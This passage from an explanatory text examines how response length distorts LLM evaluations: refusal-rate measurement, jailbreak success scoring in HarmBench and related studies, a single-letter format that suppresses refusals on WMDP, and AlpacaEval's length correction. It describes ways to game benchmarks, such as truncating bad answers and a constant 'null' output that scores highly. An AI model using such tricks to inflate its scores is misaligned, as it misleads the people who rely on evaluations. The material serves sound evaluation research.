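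*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* uses a split of this kind to check whether DatologyAI's models wrote less because they refused more. The company's four-billion-parameter model wrote 199 fewer characters per response than a comparison model, Mammoth 4B, and 99.9% of the gap came from shorter answers to questions the models answered. Across seven comparisons, refusal rates accounted for at most 1.8% of the gap in either direction. These models rarely refused questions about images, so the result is weak evidence about safety tests, where refusals are common.

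Adjusting for length is a serious mistake when length is a consequence of the behaviour. In the invented example, every 60-token answer is a refusal and every 400-token answer complies, in both the original version and the one with more refusals. An analyst who compares answers of equal length therefore finds no difference in refusal rates between the two versions, although the true effect is 30 percentage points.

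Cinelli and colleagues note one exception to the rule against adjusting for an effect of the outcome. If the treatment can affect the adjusted variable only through the outcome, the adjusted comparison correctly shows no effect when there is none. A difference that remains after adjustment would then be evidence of a real effect, but finding no difference would not show whether the treatment has an effect.

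### Total effect, controlled direct effect and rate

Researchers can ask at least three different questions about a treatment that changes length. Write Y(1) for the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and let E stand for the average over requests. The total effect is

total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

It includes everything the treatment changes, with each version writing at its own natural length. The controlled direct effect is the difference that would remain if someone held length at a fixed value m in both conditions:

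CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

A rate per unit of text divides the number of events, such as errors, by the amount of text that contains them.

A treatment can help according to one of these three quantities but not another. Suppose a model writes 400 tokens per answer and makes an average of 0.5 errors per 100 tokens, or 2 errors per answer. A new prompt halves the length to 200 tokens but adds an average of 0.2 errors per answer, whatever the length. The average answer now has 1.2 errors.

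| Quantity | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per answer, natural length | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Errors per answer, both at 200 tokens | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Errors per 100 tokens, natural length | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

The total effect matters to a user who reads one answer, because the new prompt means fewer errors in that answer. The rate matters to a publisher who needs 10,000 tokens of text, since that much text would contain 60 errors instead of 50. The controlled direct effect matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the prompt makes the model less careful.

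A safety evaluator usually needs the total effect, because people will use the model at its natural length. If a product fixes the length, as a voice assistant does when it limits every answer to about 50 words, the evaluator needs the controlled direct effect instead. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) describes a similar situation in public health. A city's injury-prevention programme reduced burns in small children, partly because parents turned down their water heaters. The city then plans to set every heater to a safe temperature and wants to know whether the programme would still be worth running. The answer depends on the programme's controlled direct effect, with water temperature held at the new level.

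The controlled direct effect can depend on the length at which responses are held fixed. In Han's test of investment warnings, the model trained on short answers still gave slightly fewer warnings than the base model at the longer assigned lengths, but not at the shorter ones. A researcher studying the mechanism should therefore test several lengths.

*Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) describes the proportion eliminated, which is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect, divided by the total effect. By Han's figures, fixing the length at 400 characters would eliminate 77% or 85% of the drop in warnings, depending on the detector, and fixing it at 200 would eliminate practically all of it. These percentages are approximate because Han measured the total effect on 48 prompts and the effects at assigned lengths on 192.

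The proportion eliminated is not necessarily the share of the effect that passed through length. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't give a meaningful mediated effect when the result depends on the level at which the mediator is fixed. Han concludes only that a change in length is enough to reproduce most of the drop. The original training could still have removed the warnings in some other way.

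Splitting the total effect into the part that passes through length and the remainder requires natural direct and indirect effects. These involve, for example, giving each treated answer the length it would have had without the treatment. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that an experiment can in principle test a controlled direct effect, but no experiment can test natural effects.

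Rates per token can also mislead. If every answer contains exactly one error, in its opening sentence, halving the length of the answers doubles the error rate without adding any errors. The method of averaging also matters. If one answer has 100 tokens, another has 900, and each contains one error, dividing total errors by total tokens gives 0.2 errors per 100 tokens, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 0.56. A refusal rate per 100 tokens would make little sense, because a model normally refuses a request once, however long its answer is.

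### How adjusting for a mediator adds bias

When length is a mediator, holding it fixed blocks part of the treatment's effect. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias if the researcher wanted the total effect. For the controlled direct effect, holding length fixed is appropriate, but the estimate can still be biased if something else influences both length and behaviour.

Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard. Hard questions produce longer answers and more errors. A new prompt halves the length of every answer and has no effect on errors:

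| Questions | Length, old prompt | Length, new prompt | Error rate, either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 10% |
| Hard | 400 tokens | 200 tokens | 40% |

The overall error rate is 25% under both prompts. An analyst who compares only the 200-token answers is comparing the old prompt's answers to easy questions with the new prompt's answers to hard ones. Their error rates are 10% and 40%, so the new prompt appears to raise the error rate by 30 percentage points.

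The prompt and the difficulty of the question both affect length, so length is what statisticians call a collider. In the full data, the two prompts face the same mix of questions. Among answers of equal length, those written under the prompt that produces shorter answers tend to be for harder questions. The graph is X → L ← U → Y, where X is the prompt, L is length, U is difficulty and Y is the behaviour being compared. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for L in this graph creates a spurious association between X and Y unless the analyst also adjusts for U.

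In the birth-weight paradox, babies of smokers had a higher risk of death than babies of non-smokers overall, but a lower risk among babies with low birth weight. A plausible explanation is that a non-smoker's low-weight baby must have some other reason for its weight, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be more dangerous than smoking.

Randomising the treatment doesn't prevent this bias, because it doesn't randomise the mediator. VanderWeele describes a randomised trial in which therapy reduced symptoms of depression and also led more patients to take antidepressants. In a regression that included antidepressant use, the drugs appeared to make depression worse, probably because patients in more difficult circumstances were more likely to take them.

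Unlike medical researchers, evaluators of language models can give the same question to both versions of a model and compare the results question by question. This removes the bias from difficulty in the example above, but not the bias from causes that vary between two attempts at the same question. For instance, a model may happen to choose a poor approach in its second sentence and then write a long answer that ends in an error.

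*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes its result on length as an adjusted association rather than a causal effect, because the experiment didn't randomise length. Han came to a similar view after adding the logarithm of length to a regression on the investment warnings. The sign of the effect flipped, as if training on short answers had made warnings more likely. Han rejected this result as over-adjusted and assigned the lengths instead.

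Logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals, causes a further difficulty because it expresses effects as odds ratios. VanderWeele explains that these can change when an analyst adds a variable to the model, even without any confounding or mediation. Suppose half of the answers in each condition are long and half short, and a treatment raises the rate of some behaviour from 20% to 50% among short answers and from 50% to 80% among long ones. The odds ratio is 4 in each group but 3.4 for all answers together, where the rate rises from 35% to 65%. The difference is 30 percentage points in every case. When the outcome is common, comparing odds ratios with and without length can therefore hide mediation, while comparing differences in rates doesn't have this problem.

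VanderWeele notes that random error in measuring a mediator typically makes the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large. A token count, though exact, is a rough measure of how much an answer covers, since some text is formatting or repetition. If coverage is the real mediator, adjusting for token count removes only part of its influence, and the rest looks like a direct effect of the treatment.

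### Comparisons that keep only long answers

Some analysts adjust for length by discarding short answers. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) lists dropping observations for reasons that arise after treatment among the common ways to distort an experiment. Because refusals tend to be short, discarding short answers can remove all of them and completely hide a treatment's effect on how often the model refuses.

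If the two invented versions from above receive the same 1,000 requests, the original refuses 10% of them and the modified one refuses 40%, always in 60 tokens. An analyst who keeps only answers of at least 100 tokens is left with 900 from the original and 600 from the modified version. None of these is a refusal, so the 30-point difference in refusal rates disappears.

The remaining answers are also unsuitable for comparing other behaviour. Suppose the modified version refuses the same 100 requests as the original plus 300 borderline ones. The original version's answers contain harmful details for 20% of those 300 requests and 2% of the other 600, which both versions answer identically. Among the long answers, 8% of the original version's are harmful (72 of 900), compared with 2% of the modified version's (12 of 600). The modified version's rate is lower only because it refuses the riskier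 requests. Restricting the comparison to the 600 requests that both versions answered would show that their answers are equally safe, but it would leave out the benefit of the extra refusals.

The same mistake occurs in research on people. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under different names. Officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. The researchers then compared the friendliness of the replies. If the least friendly officials ignored Latino senders but sent curt replies to the others, the replies to Latino senders would look friendlier on average, despite the discrimination.

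Han found a case of this in the Korean model, if declining to choose an answer is treated like giving a short response. The test had 8,139 questions about social groups that lacked the information needed to answer them. A round of safety training cut the number of stereotyped answers from 1,397 to 535, and the number that went against the stereotype from 223 to 40. Of the 535 stereotyped answers, 517 were to questions that had also received a stereotyped answer before the training. The stereotyped share of all answers rose from 86% to 93% mainly because the model had stopped answering most of the other questions, though the rise looks like an increase in bias.

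### The case for and against adjustment

Adjusting for length is most justified when length can raise a score without improving the answer. A developer can make a model wordier by adding one line to its prompt, and a benchmark that rewards this is a poor guide to quality. Dubois and colleagues' correction, which estimates the result if the answers were equally long, brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to a ranking based on human votes. This is useful evidence because the correction did not use the human ranking, but human voters may also favour long answers.

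Equal-length comparisons can also help people choose a better fix. Without one, Han might have concluded that training on short answers had destroyed the model's ability to give investment warnings, even though asking for longer answers may restore some of them without retraining.

One argument against adjusting for length is that the total effect describes what users experience, and a well-run experiment can estimate it without any assumptions about length. If a prompt prevents errors by making answers shorter, users still benefit, but adjusting for length removes that benefit from the estimate. Adjustment also assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both length and behaviour, which the answers can't confirm. When two versions write at very different lengths, there are few answers of similar length to compare, so the regression must extrapolate.

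Most of these objections concern adjusting for length after the responses have been generated. Assigning the length in advance avoids the bias from hidden causes, but it requires a way to change length and nothing else. Nguyen and colleagues call such a change an ideal intervention and think real changes to a programme are unlikely to qualify. A request for 100 words may also lead a model to drop its lists or caveats, and a response cap removes whatever comes last. Han used an instruction because a cap could have cut off warnings at the end of an answer.

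The models did not follow Han's instruction equally well. When asked for 800 characters, the base model wrote a median of 1,062, while the version trained to include warnings wrote 620. Han compared the models by requested length because sorting the answers by actual length would have brought back the bias that assigning lengths was meant to avoid. The results therefore show how the models differ under the same length instruction. This difference approximates a controlled direct effect only if the models' actual lengths are also similar.

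## How length distorts measured refusal rates

A measured refusal rate can change with response length even when a model declines the same requests. The size of the distortion depends on how the evaluator recognises a refusal. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper on safety tests for chatbots, lists phrase matching, trained classifiers and general-purpose language models as common methods. Length can affect all three, most visibly phrase matching.

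### False refusals in long answers

A listed refusal phrase can appear in an answer that isn't a refusal. A model that drafts a letter of apology may write "I'm sorry", and a helpful answer about medicines may end with a disclaimer that begins "As an AI". Longer answers offer more opportunities for such matches.

Suppose each 100 tokens of compliant text has a 2% chance of containing a listed phrase, regardless of what came before. Phrase matching will then misclassify a fraction 1 − 0.98^(n/100) of n-token compliant answers as refusals. The last column of the table shows the refusal rate an evaluator would report for a model that actually refuses 10% of requests, if phrase matching catches every real refusal.

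| Length of compliant answers | Compliant answers mistaken for refusals | Reported refusal rate (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| 500 tokens | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 tokens | 18.3% | 26.5% |

A system prompt that lengthened compliant answers from 100 tokens to 500 would appear to raise the refusal rate by almost seven percentage points. In tests with harmful requests, the same error lowers the measured attack success rate, because evaluators who use phrase matching count an answer as a success only if it contains no refusal phrases.

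Searching only the opening words for refusal phrases would keep the error from growing with response length. In one dataset from *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on tests for social bias, every response that opened with such a phrase was a real refusal. This approach misses refusals that begin with an explanation, but these seem to be uncommon. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues classified answers from 16 models to 200 harmful requests and found that, on average, only 3% of refusals began this way.

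### Refusals without a listed phrase

Phrase matching also misses refusals whose wording isn't on the list. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) measures both kinds of error on 200 answers from 32 models. Human annotators considered 94 of these answers to be refusals. The paper compares a list of 31 phrases with a judge fine-tuned to recognise refusals, and its accuracy figures imply these counts:

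| Method | Refusals found, out of 94 | Other answers mistaken for refusals, out of 106 | Reported refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94 | 0 | 47.0% |
| Phrase matching | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 87 | 13 | 50.0% |

In this sample, phrase matching understated the refusal rate by 18.5 percentage points because it missed far more refusals than it wrongly counted. The judge mistook more answers for refusals than phrase matching did, but its refusal rate was close to the human one because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel for a model that rarely refuses, so with the same error rates, the judge would give a refusal rate of about 16% for a model that declines 5% of requests.

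Phrase matching does better on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of XSTest answers, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for such prompts. It cites an earlier check against three annotators and notes that other researchers can reproduce phrase-matching results more easily than a proprietary judge's verdicts.

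*Beyond Shallow Alignment* notes that base models don't reliably use standard refusal phrases, so phrase matching can miss their refusals. Phrase matching found refusals in 0.4% of a base model's answers, while the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 found them in 3.2%. For the fine-tuned versions, LlamaGuard-3 usually gave the lower figure. Phrase matching may therefore exaggerate how much fine-tuning increases refusals.

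Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the share had fallen to between 0% and 4%. One refusal from Claude Opus 4.6 began "I'm not going to help with this", which contains neither an apology nor "I cannot". Typography can also matter, as the original phrase rule in *Refusal Is Not Scored* did not recognise the curly apostrophes in several of the refusals.

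### The response cap in HarmBench

The response cap can determine whether a listed phrase appears in the scored text. While developing *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of tokens a model generated could change the attack success rate by up to 30% with phrase matching. The measured rate fell as answers got longer. Earlier studies had used different caps, so the researchers considered comparisons between those papers "effectively meaningless". They fixed the cap at 512 tokens and trained their own judge from Llama 2 13B. The judge's scores depended less on the cap.

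Two kinds of answer could produce this fall. In the first, the model complies and then adds a disclaimer that contains a listed phrase. A low cap cuts off the disclaimer, so phrase matching counts the answer as a success, but under a high cap it counts the answer as a refusal. In the second, the model begins with "Sure, here is" and then declines. A low cap cuts off the refusal, so phrase matching wrongly counts the answer as a success, while a high cap leaves the refusal in. Raising the cap therefore makes the score less accurate for the first kind of answer and more accurate for the second.

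Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the effect of output length here is more a symptom of a faulty judge than a confounding factor. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so they see no plausible reason for the true success rate to fall as outputs get longer. HarmBench's method of generating answers supports this argument. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a longer answer began with the same text as its shorter version. Raising the length cap could reveal harmful content that came late in an answer but couldn't remove any, so with an accurate judge the success rate would have stayed the same or risen.

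Mazeika and colleagues also tested judges on unusual answers, and many judges from earlier studies did poorly. Some answers began with a refusal and then complied, while others were random harmless paragraphs. Phrase matching typically gets both wrong, because it detects the opening refusal in the first and finds no refusal phrase in the second.

A fixed cap on answer length removes one difference between studies, but it doesn't affect all answers equally. *SafeChain* (2025), which tested early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, found that unsafe answers tended to be longer than safe ones. A cap would therefore have cut more text from the unsafe answers, and a judge might have missed harmful details near the end of them.

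### Judge errors that differ between models

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the rates must measure the same thing. A rate based on single answers, for example, should not be compared with one that counts a request as successful if any of several answers succeeds. The second is measurement validity, which means the rates must be accurate. This condition is not met if the judge's errors differ between models, even if the evaluator standardises everything else.

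Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful. The expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally safe models appear to differ by 14 percentage points, although the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The table includes the error rates that follow from their numbers.

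| Model | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

If one model writes longer answers than another, the judge has more text in which to find something harmful, so it may recognise more successful attacks on that model and also raise more false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) describes this trade-off for detectors that check an answer while the model is still writing it. The paper reports errors separately for five length groups, because an average can hide a concentration of false alarms among long, safe answers.

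An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the measured rate by solving the equation for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For model B, this gives (60% − 30%) ÷ (90% − 30%), or 50%. The correction works only if the evaluator uses human labels to estimate the error rates separately for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing these separate rates, but researchers rarely do.

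The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### The case for scoring the full answer

Researchers still disagree on how much of an answer to score. Some have the model generate a fixed number of tokens, and others give the judge a fixed number. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue for scoring the whole answer, up to the end-of-turn token, because this is closest to what people receive when they chat with a model.

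Scoring the full answer makes the choice of judge more important. Phrase matching would wrongly count more answers as refusals for models that write at length. Trained judges can also disagree substantially. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench judge with one from StrongREJECT, another benchmark, on about 5.3 million answers. The resulting success rates differed by up to 24% across four models derived from Mistral 7B, and by up to 25% for particular attacks. Such differences could come from wording and format as well as length.

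Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking a small sample of answers by hand, such as 100, for each new attack or defence. A sample of that size would reveal only large errors. If 50 of the 100 answers were failed attacks and the judge counted 30% of those as successful, the margin of error on that 30% would be about 13 percentage points.

The number of test prompts also limits what an evaluator can detect. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a 50% success rate on 150 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. A spurious seven-point difference, like the one in the phrase-matching illustration, would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single test of that size. But repeating the test would not average it out, because the error is always in the same direction.

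### Success rates of 96.0% and 2.7% for the same attack

The scoring method can completely change a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight types of jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. They tested each type with 50 harmful requests on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 150 cases per type.

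For one of the eight jailbreak types, phrase matching counted 144 successes (96.0%), a fine-tuned classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a judge based on Qwen3-30B counted four (2.7%). The Qwen3 judge scored refusals as zero and rated other answers by how specific and convincing they were. This type ranked first by phrase matching and last by the Qwen3 judge.

The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to this type of request and found that 31 only restated it. Such an answer is useless to the person asking, but it contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts it as a success. A model that often gives short, irrelevant answers can therefore look more dangerous than one that refuses at length.

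Phrase matching also undercounted successes for two other types of jailbreak on Vicuna. It counted 20 out of 50 where the Qwen3 judge counted 22, and 46 out of 50 where the judge counted 50. Some of Vicuna's answers probably included a listed refusal phrase and then complied.

Over all eight jailbreak types and three models, the average success rate was 68.3% by phrase matching, 20.0% by the fine-tuned classifier and 26.8% by the Qwen3 judge. The two trained scorers differed in more than strictness. For another type of jailbreak, the classifier counted no successes, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150.

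These gaps reflect more than scoring error, because the three methods used different rules to choose among answers when a jailbreak produced several for one request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. In a separate experiment, one researcher's informal reading put the success rate at about 42%, much closer to the Qwen3 judge's 50% than to the 100% from phrase matching.

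### Answers that fit neither label

Measuring a refusal rate requires labelling every answer as a refusal or not, but models can decline in different ways. Li and colleagues found that 23% of refusals gave no reason. Another 70% described the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, and most of the rest cited the model's rules. In 39% of refusals, the model also provided something the user had not asked for, such as safer information on the topic.

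A refusal without a reason may be a single sentence, while one that gives reasons and alternative information can be as long as a normal answer, so evaluators can't reliably identify refusals by length. Refusals may also have become longer over time, since GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%.

Partial help is even harder to label. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its judge to count a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as an answer, which prevents the typical phrase-matching error. It defines a refusal as a response that explicitly declines and doesn't deliver the harmful information. But a model may also discuss a harmful topic in general terms and omit the usable details without explicitly declining. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts such a response as a refusal, although *Safety Mid-Training* would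 not. Under Li and colleagues' rules, it would be partial compliance if it delivered a recognisable part of what the user requested, and a refusal otherwise.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* adds a third label, "ambiguous", for cases such as a model asking for text the user forgot to include. Its judge also counts vague warnings with no substantive content as refusals, whether or not they contain a listed phrase.

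People also often disagree about how to label mixed answers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the examples that divided the annotators were partial compliance, which WildGuard labelled as refusals. Longer answers have more room for both warnings and help, so a prompt that lengthens answers may also increase the share that evaluators label inconsistently.

Overall accuracy can hide these problems. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted answers into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, using phrase matching for the obvious refusals and language models for the rest. They measured agreement with human labels by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the method finds). The overall F1 score was about 92%, mainly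 because full refusals were common and easy to recognise. F1 was 98.4% for full refusals, but only 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for compliance. The labelling models often classed compliant answers as partial refusals because they interpreted parts of the text as reluctance.

A judge can also mislabel substantive answers as refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three annotators reviewed 500 answers that the judge, a small language model, had labelled as refusals. The majority found a substantive answer in 136 of them (27.2%). Correcting for this error left the paper's main result stable or slightly stronger in 24 of 26 models. The paper mentions that the judge may be unreliable on "one or two verbose models", so wordiness may have contributed to some of the mistakes.

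### Refusal length and the group in the request

Two models can have the same refusal rate and still treat requests differently. Khorramrouz and Levy tested this on three 2024 models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) using 800 templates for harmful requests about a group of people, changing only the group.

To compare the length of refusals, they selected the requests that a model had refused for every group in a category, such as gender or religion. The refusal rate was therefore 100% for all groups, but the length of the refusals varied. For example, refusals of requests about men were on average significantly longer than refusals of the same requests about other genders. The differences in length were statistically significant for every model and category except sexual orientation in Llama.

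A longer refusal may explain more or only repeat itself, and length alone doesn't show which. Differences in length could also distort a comparison of refusal rates. If the longer refusals of requests about men are more likely to contain a listed phrase, phrase matching will miss fewer of them, and the model will appear to refuse these requests more often than equally unacceptable requests about other groups. Khorramrouz and Levy reduced this risk by having language models classify the answers that phrase matching had not caught.

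### Single-letter answers

A strict limit on answer format can change whether a model refuses. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Evaluators usually tell the model to reply with only the letter of the correct option.

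The researchers also asked Llama-3.1-8B each question ten times without the options, and Qwen3-8B eight times. Phrase matching found refusals in 10.1% of Llama's open-ended answers and 1.3% of Qwen's. The models almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended answers.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the format changed the models' behaviour, because the researchers measured refusals differently in each format. They searched up to 256 tokens of each open answer for refusal phrases, but in the multiple-choice format they checked only whether the most probable first token was one of the four answer letters.

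A second experiment kept the answer options and varied only the instructions, using the same measure in every condition. It used 154 questions that Llama had usually refused in the open format but answered correctly in the multiple-choice format. The measure was the probability that the answer would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers. Without instructions, this probability was about 0.5. With an instruction to reply with only a letter, it fell to about 0.05, and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. Telling the model only that this was a multiple-choice question had much less effect. Placing the instruction in the system prompt or in the user's message made no clear difference.

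The instruction therefore changed the behaviour itself. A response cap, by contrast, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged up to the cutoff. With a one-token cap and no instruction, the probability of "I" would still have been about 0.5.

Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusal inside the network. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect. The increase was small and did not occur in Qwen, so the evidence for this explanation is limited.

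The results also come from just two eight-billion-parameter models and an unusually restrictive format, in which a single-letter answer leaves no room for a refusal. A high score on WMDP therefore shows that a model knows the answers, but not whether it would give them in an ordinary conversation. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend testing the same questions in an open format as well. The effect may not extend to milder limits on length. A request for 100 words leaves enough room to refuse, and the length penalties that shortened the answers of Qwen3-4B and other small reasoning models changed their refusal rates only slightly.

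Evaluators also need a different way to detect refusals when answers are this short. The rule in *Refusal Is Not Scored* takes length into account, which makes no sense for a numeric rating because a compliant answer is a single character. The researchers therefore applied the rule only to the written explanations accompanying the ratings.

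## Length in automatic judgements of quality

A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information, or it may only look more thorough. A judge's quality score can reflect both.

### AlpacaEval under concise and verbose prompts

In 2024, the problem was clearest in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions of the kind people give a chat assistant. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer and outputs the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline was also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, so that version scored exactly 50% against itself.

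Dubois and colleagues ran several models under three conditions: with no extra instruction, with a request to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates of four of these models before and after a correction for length.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
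|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on one sentence in the prompt that asked for concise or verbose answers. Such a change could reverse a ranking. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 scored almost the same under the standard prompt, but Claude 2.1 prompted to be verbose scored 15 percentage points higher than the older GPT-4 prompted to be concise.

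AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected because, in the data analysed, people showed a preference for long answers similar to the automatic judge's. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to make their models wordier.

### The length-controlled win rate

The corrected score estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. In causal terms, it is an estimate of a controlled direct effect. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

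P(m beats b) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

where σ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models. The length difference, d, is the length of the tested model's answer minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d across instructions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The last term allows for instructions that are easier or harder for the baseline, with γ_x for the difficulty and the ψ terms for how much each model's results depend on it.

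The tanh function is roughly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so it limits the influence of very large length differences. If two models are equally good and φ is 1, a model whose answer is longer by one, two or three standard deviations has a 68%, 72% or 73% probability of winning. Without tanh, these figures would be 73%, 88% and 95%, which would imply that a judge keeps responding strongly to extra text in an answer that is already very long.

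The formula must also give consistent results when the two models swap places. If A has a 68% chance of beating B, B must have a 32% chance of beating A, and a model compared with itself must score 50%. Swapping the models reverses the sign of every term, including the length term, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two probabilities add up to 100%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not preserve this property.

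After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The method estimates the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models together, and fits the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

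The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the tested models, the typical variation between the three prompts fell from about a quarter of the average win rate to a tenth. The gap that remained between concise and standard answers could be because the correction was too weak or because the concise answers really were worse.

The correction also changed the leaderboard of March 2024. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral trained on preference data, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained with human or automated preferences, which fits the suspicion that some of them had benefited from the judge's bias towards longer answers.

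The estimate of φ for each model depends on whether the judge favours that model more on instructions where its answers are relatively long. If a model writes more about subjects it knows well, the regression may therefore attribute part of its better performance to length. The difficulty term only partly corrects for this, because it describes what is hard for the baseline.

### Deliberate truncation

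A dishonest developer could exploit the correction by cutting bad answers to a few characters and keeping only the good answers that are about as long as the baseline's. The truncated answers would then lose. An unrestricted regression would attribute these losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

To limit this, Dubois and colleagues use regularisation, a penalty that discourages large values of φ. The regression then attributes poor results first to the model's general weakness, and only the remainder to length. They tested the attack by truncating answers from GPT-4. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the correction raised to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty barely affected models that did not use the attack, but even with it the attack gained 8.5 percentage points.

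Two simpler corrections were also available. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across prompts | Gain from truncation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
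| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced score is easy to exploit because each group counts for half of the result, however few answers it contains. A developer can leave a few excellent long answers in one group and truncate the rest.

Other kinds of cheating remain possible. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "null" model, which always gives the same irrelevant output, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. This was higher than its raw win rate of 76.9% because the output was short.

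### Agreement with human votes

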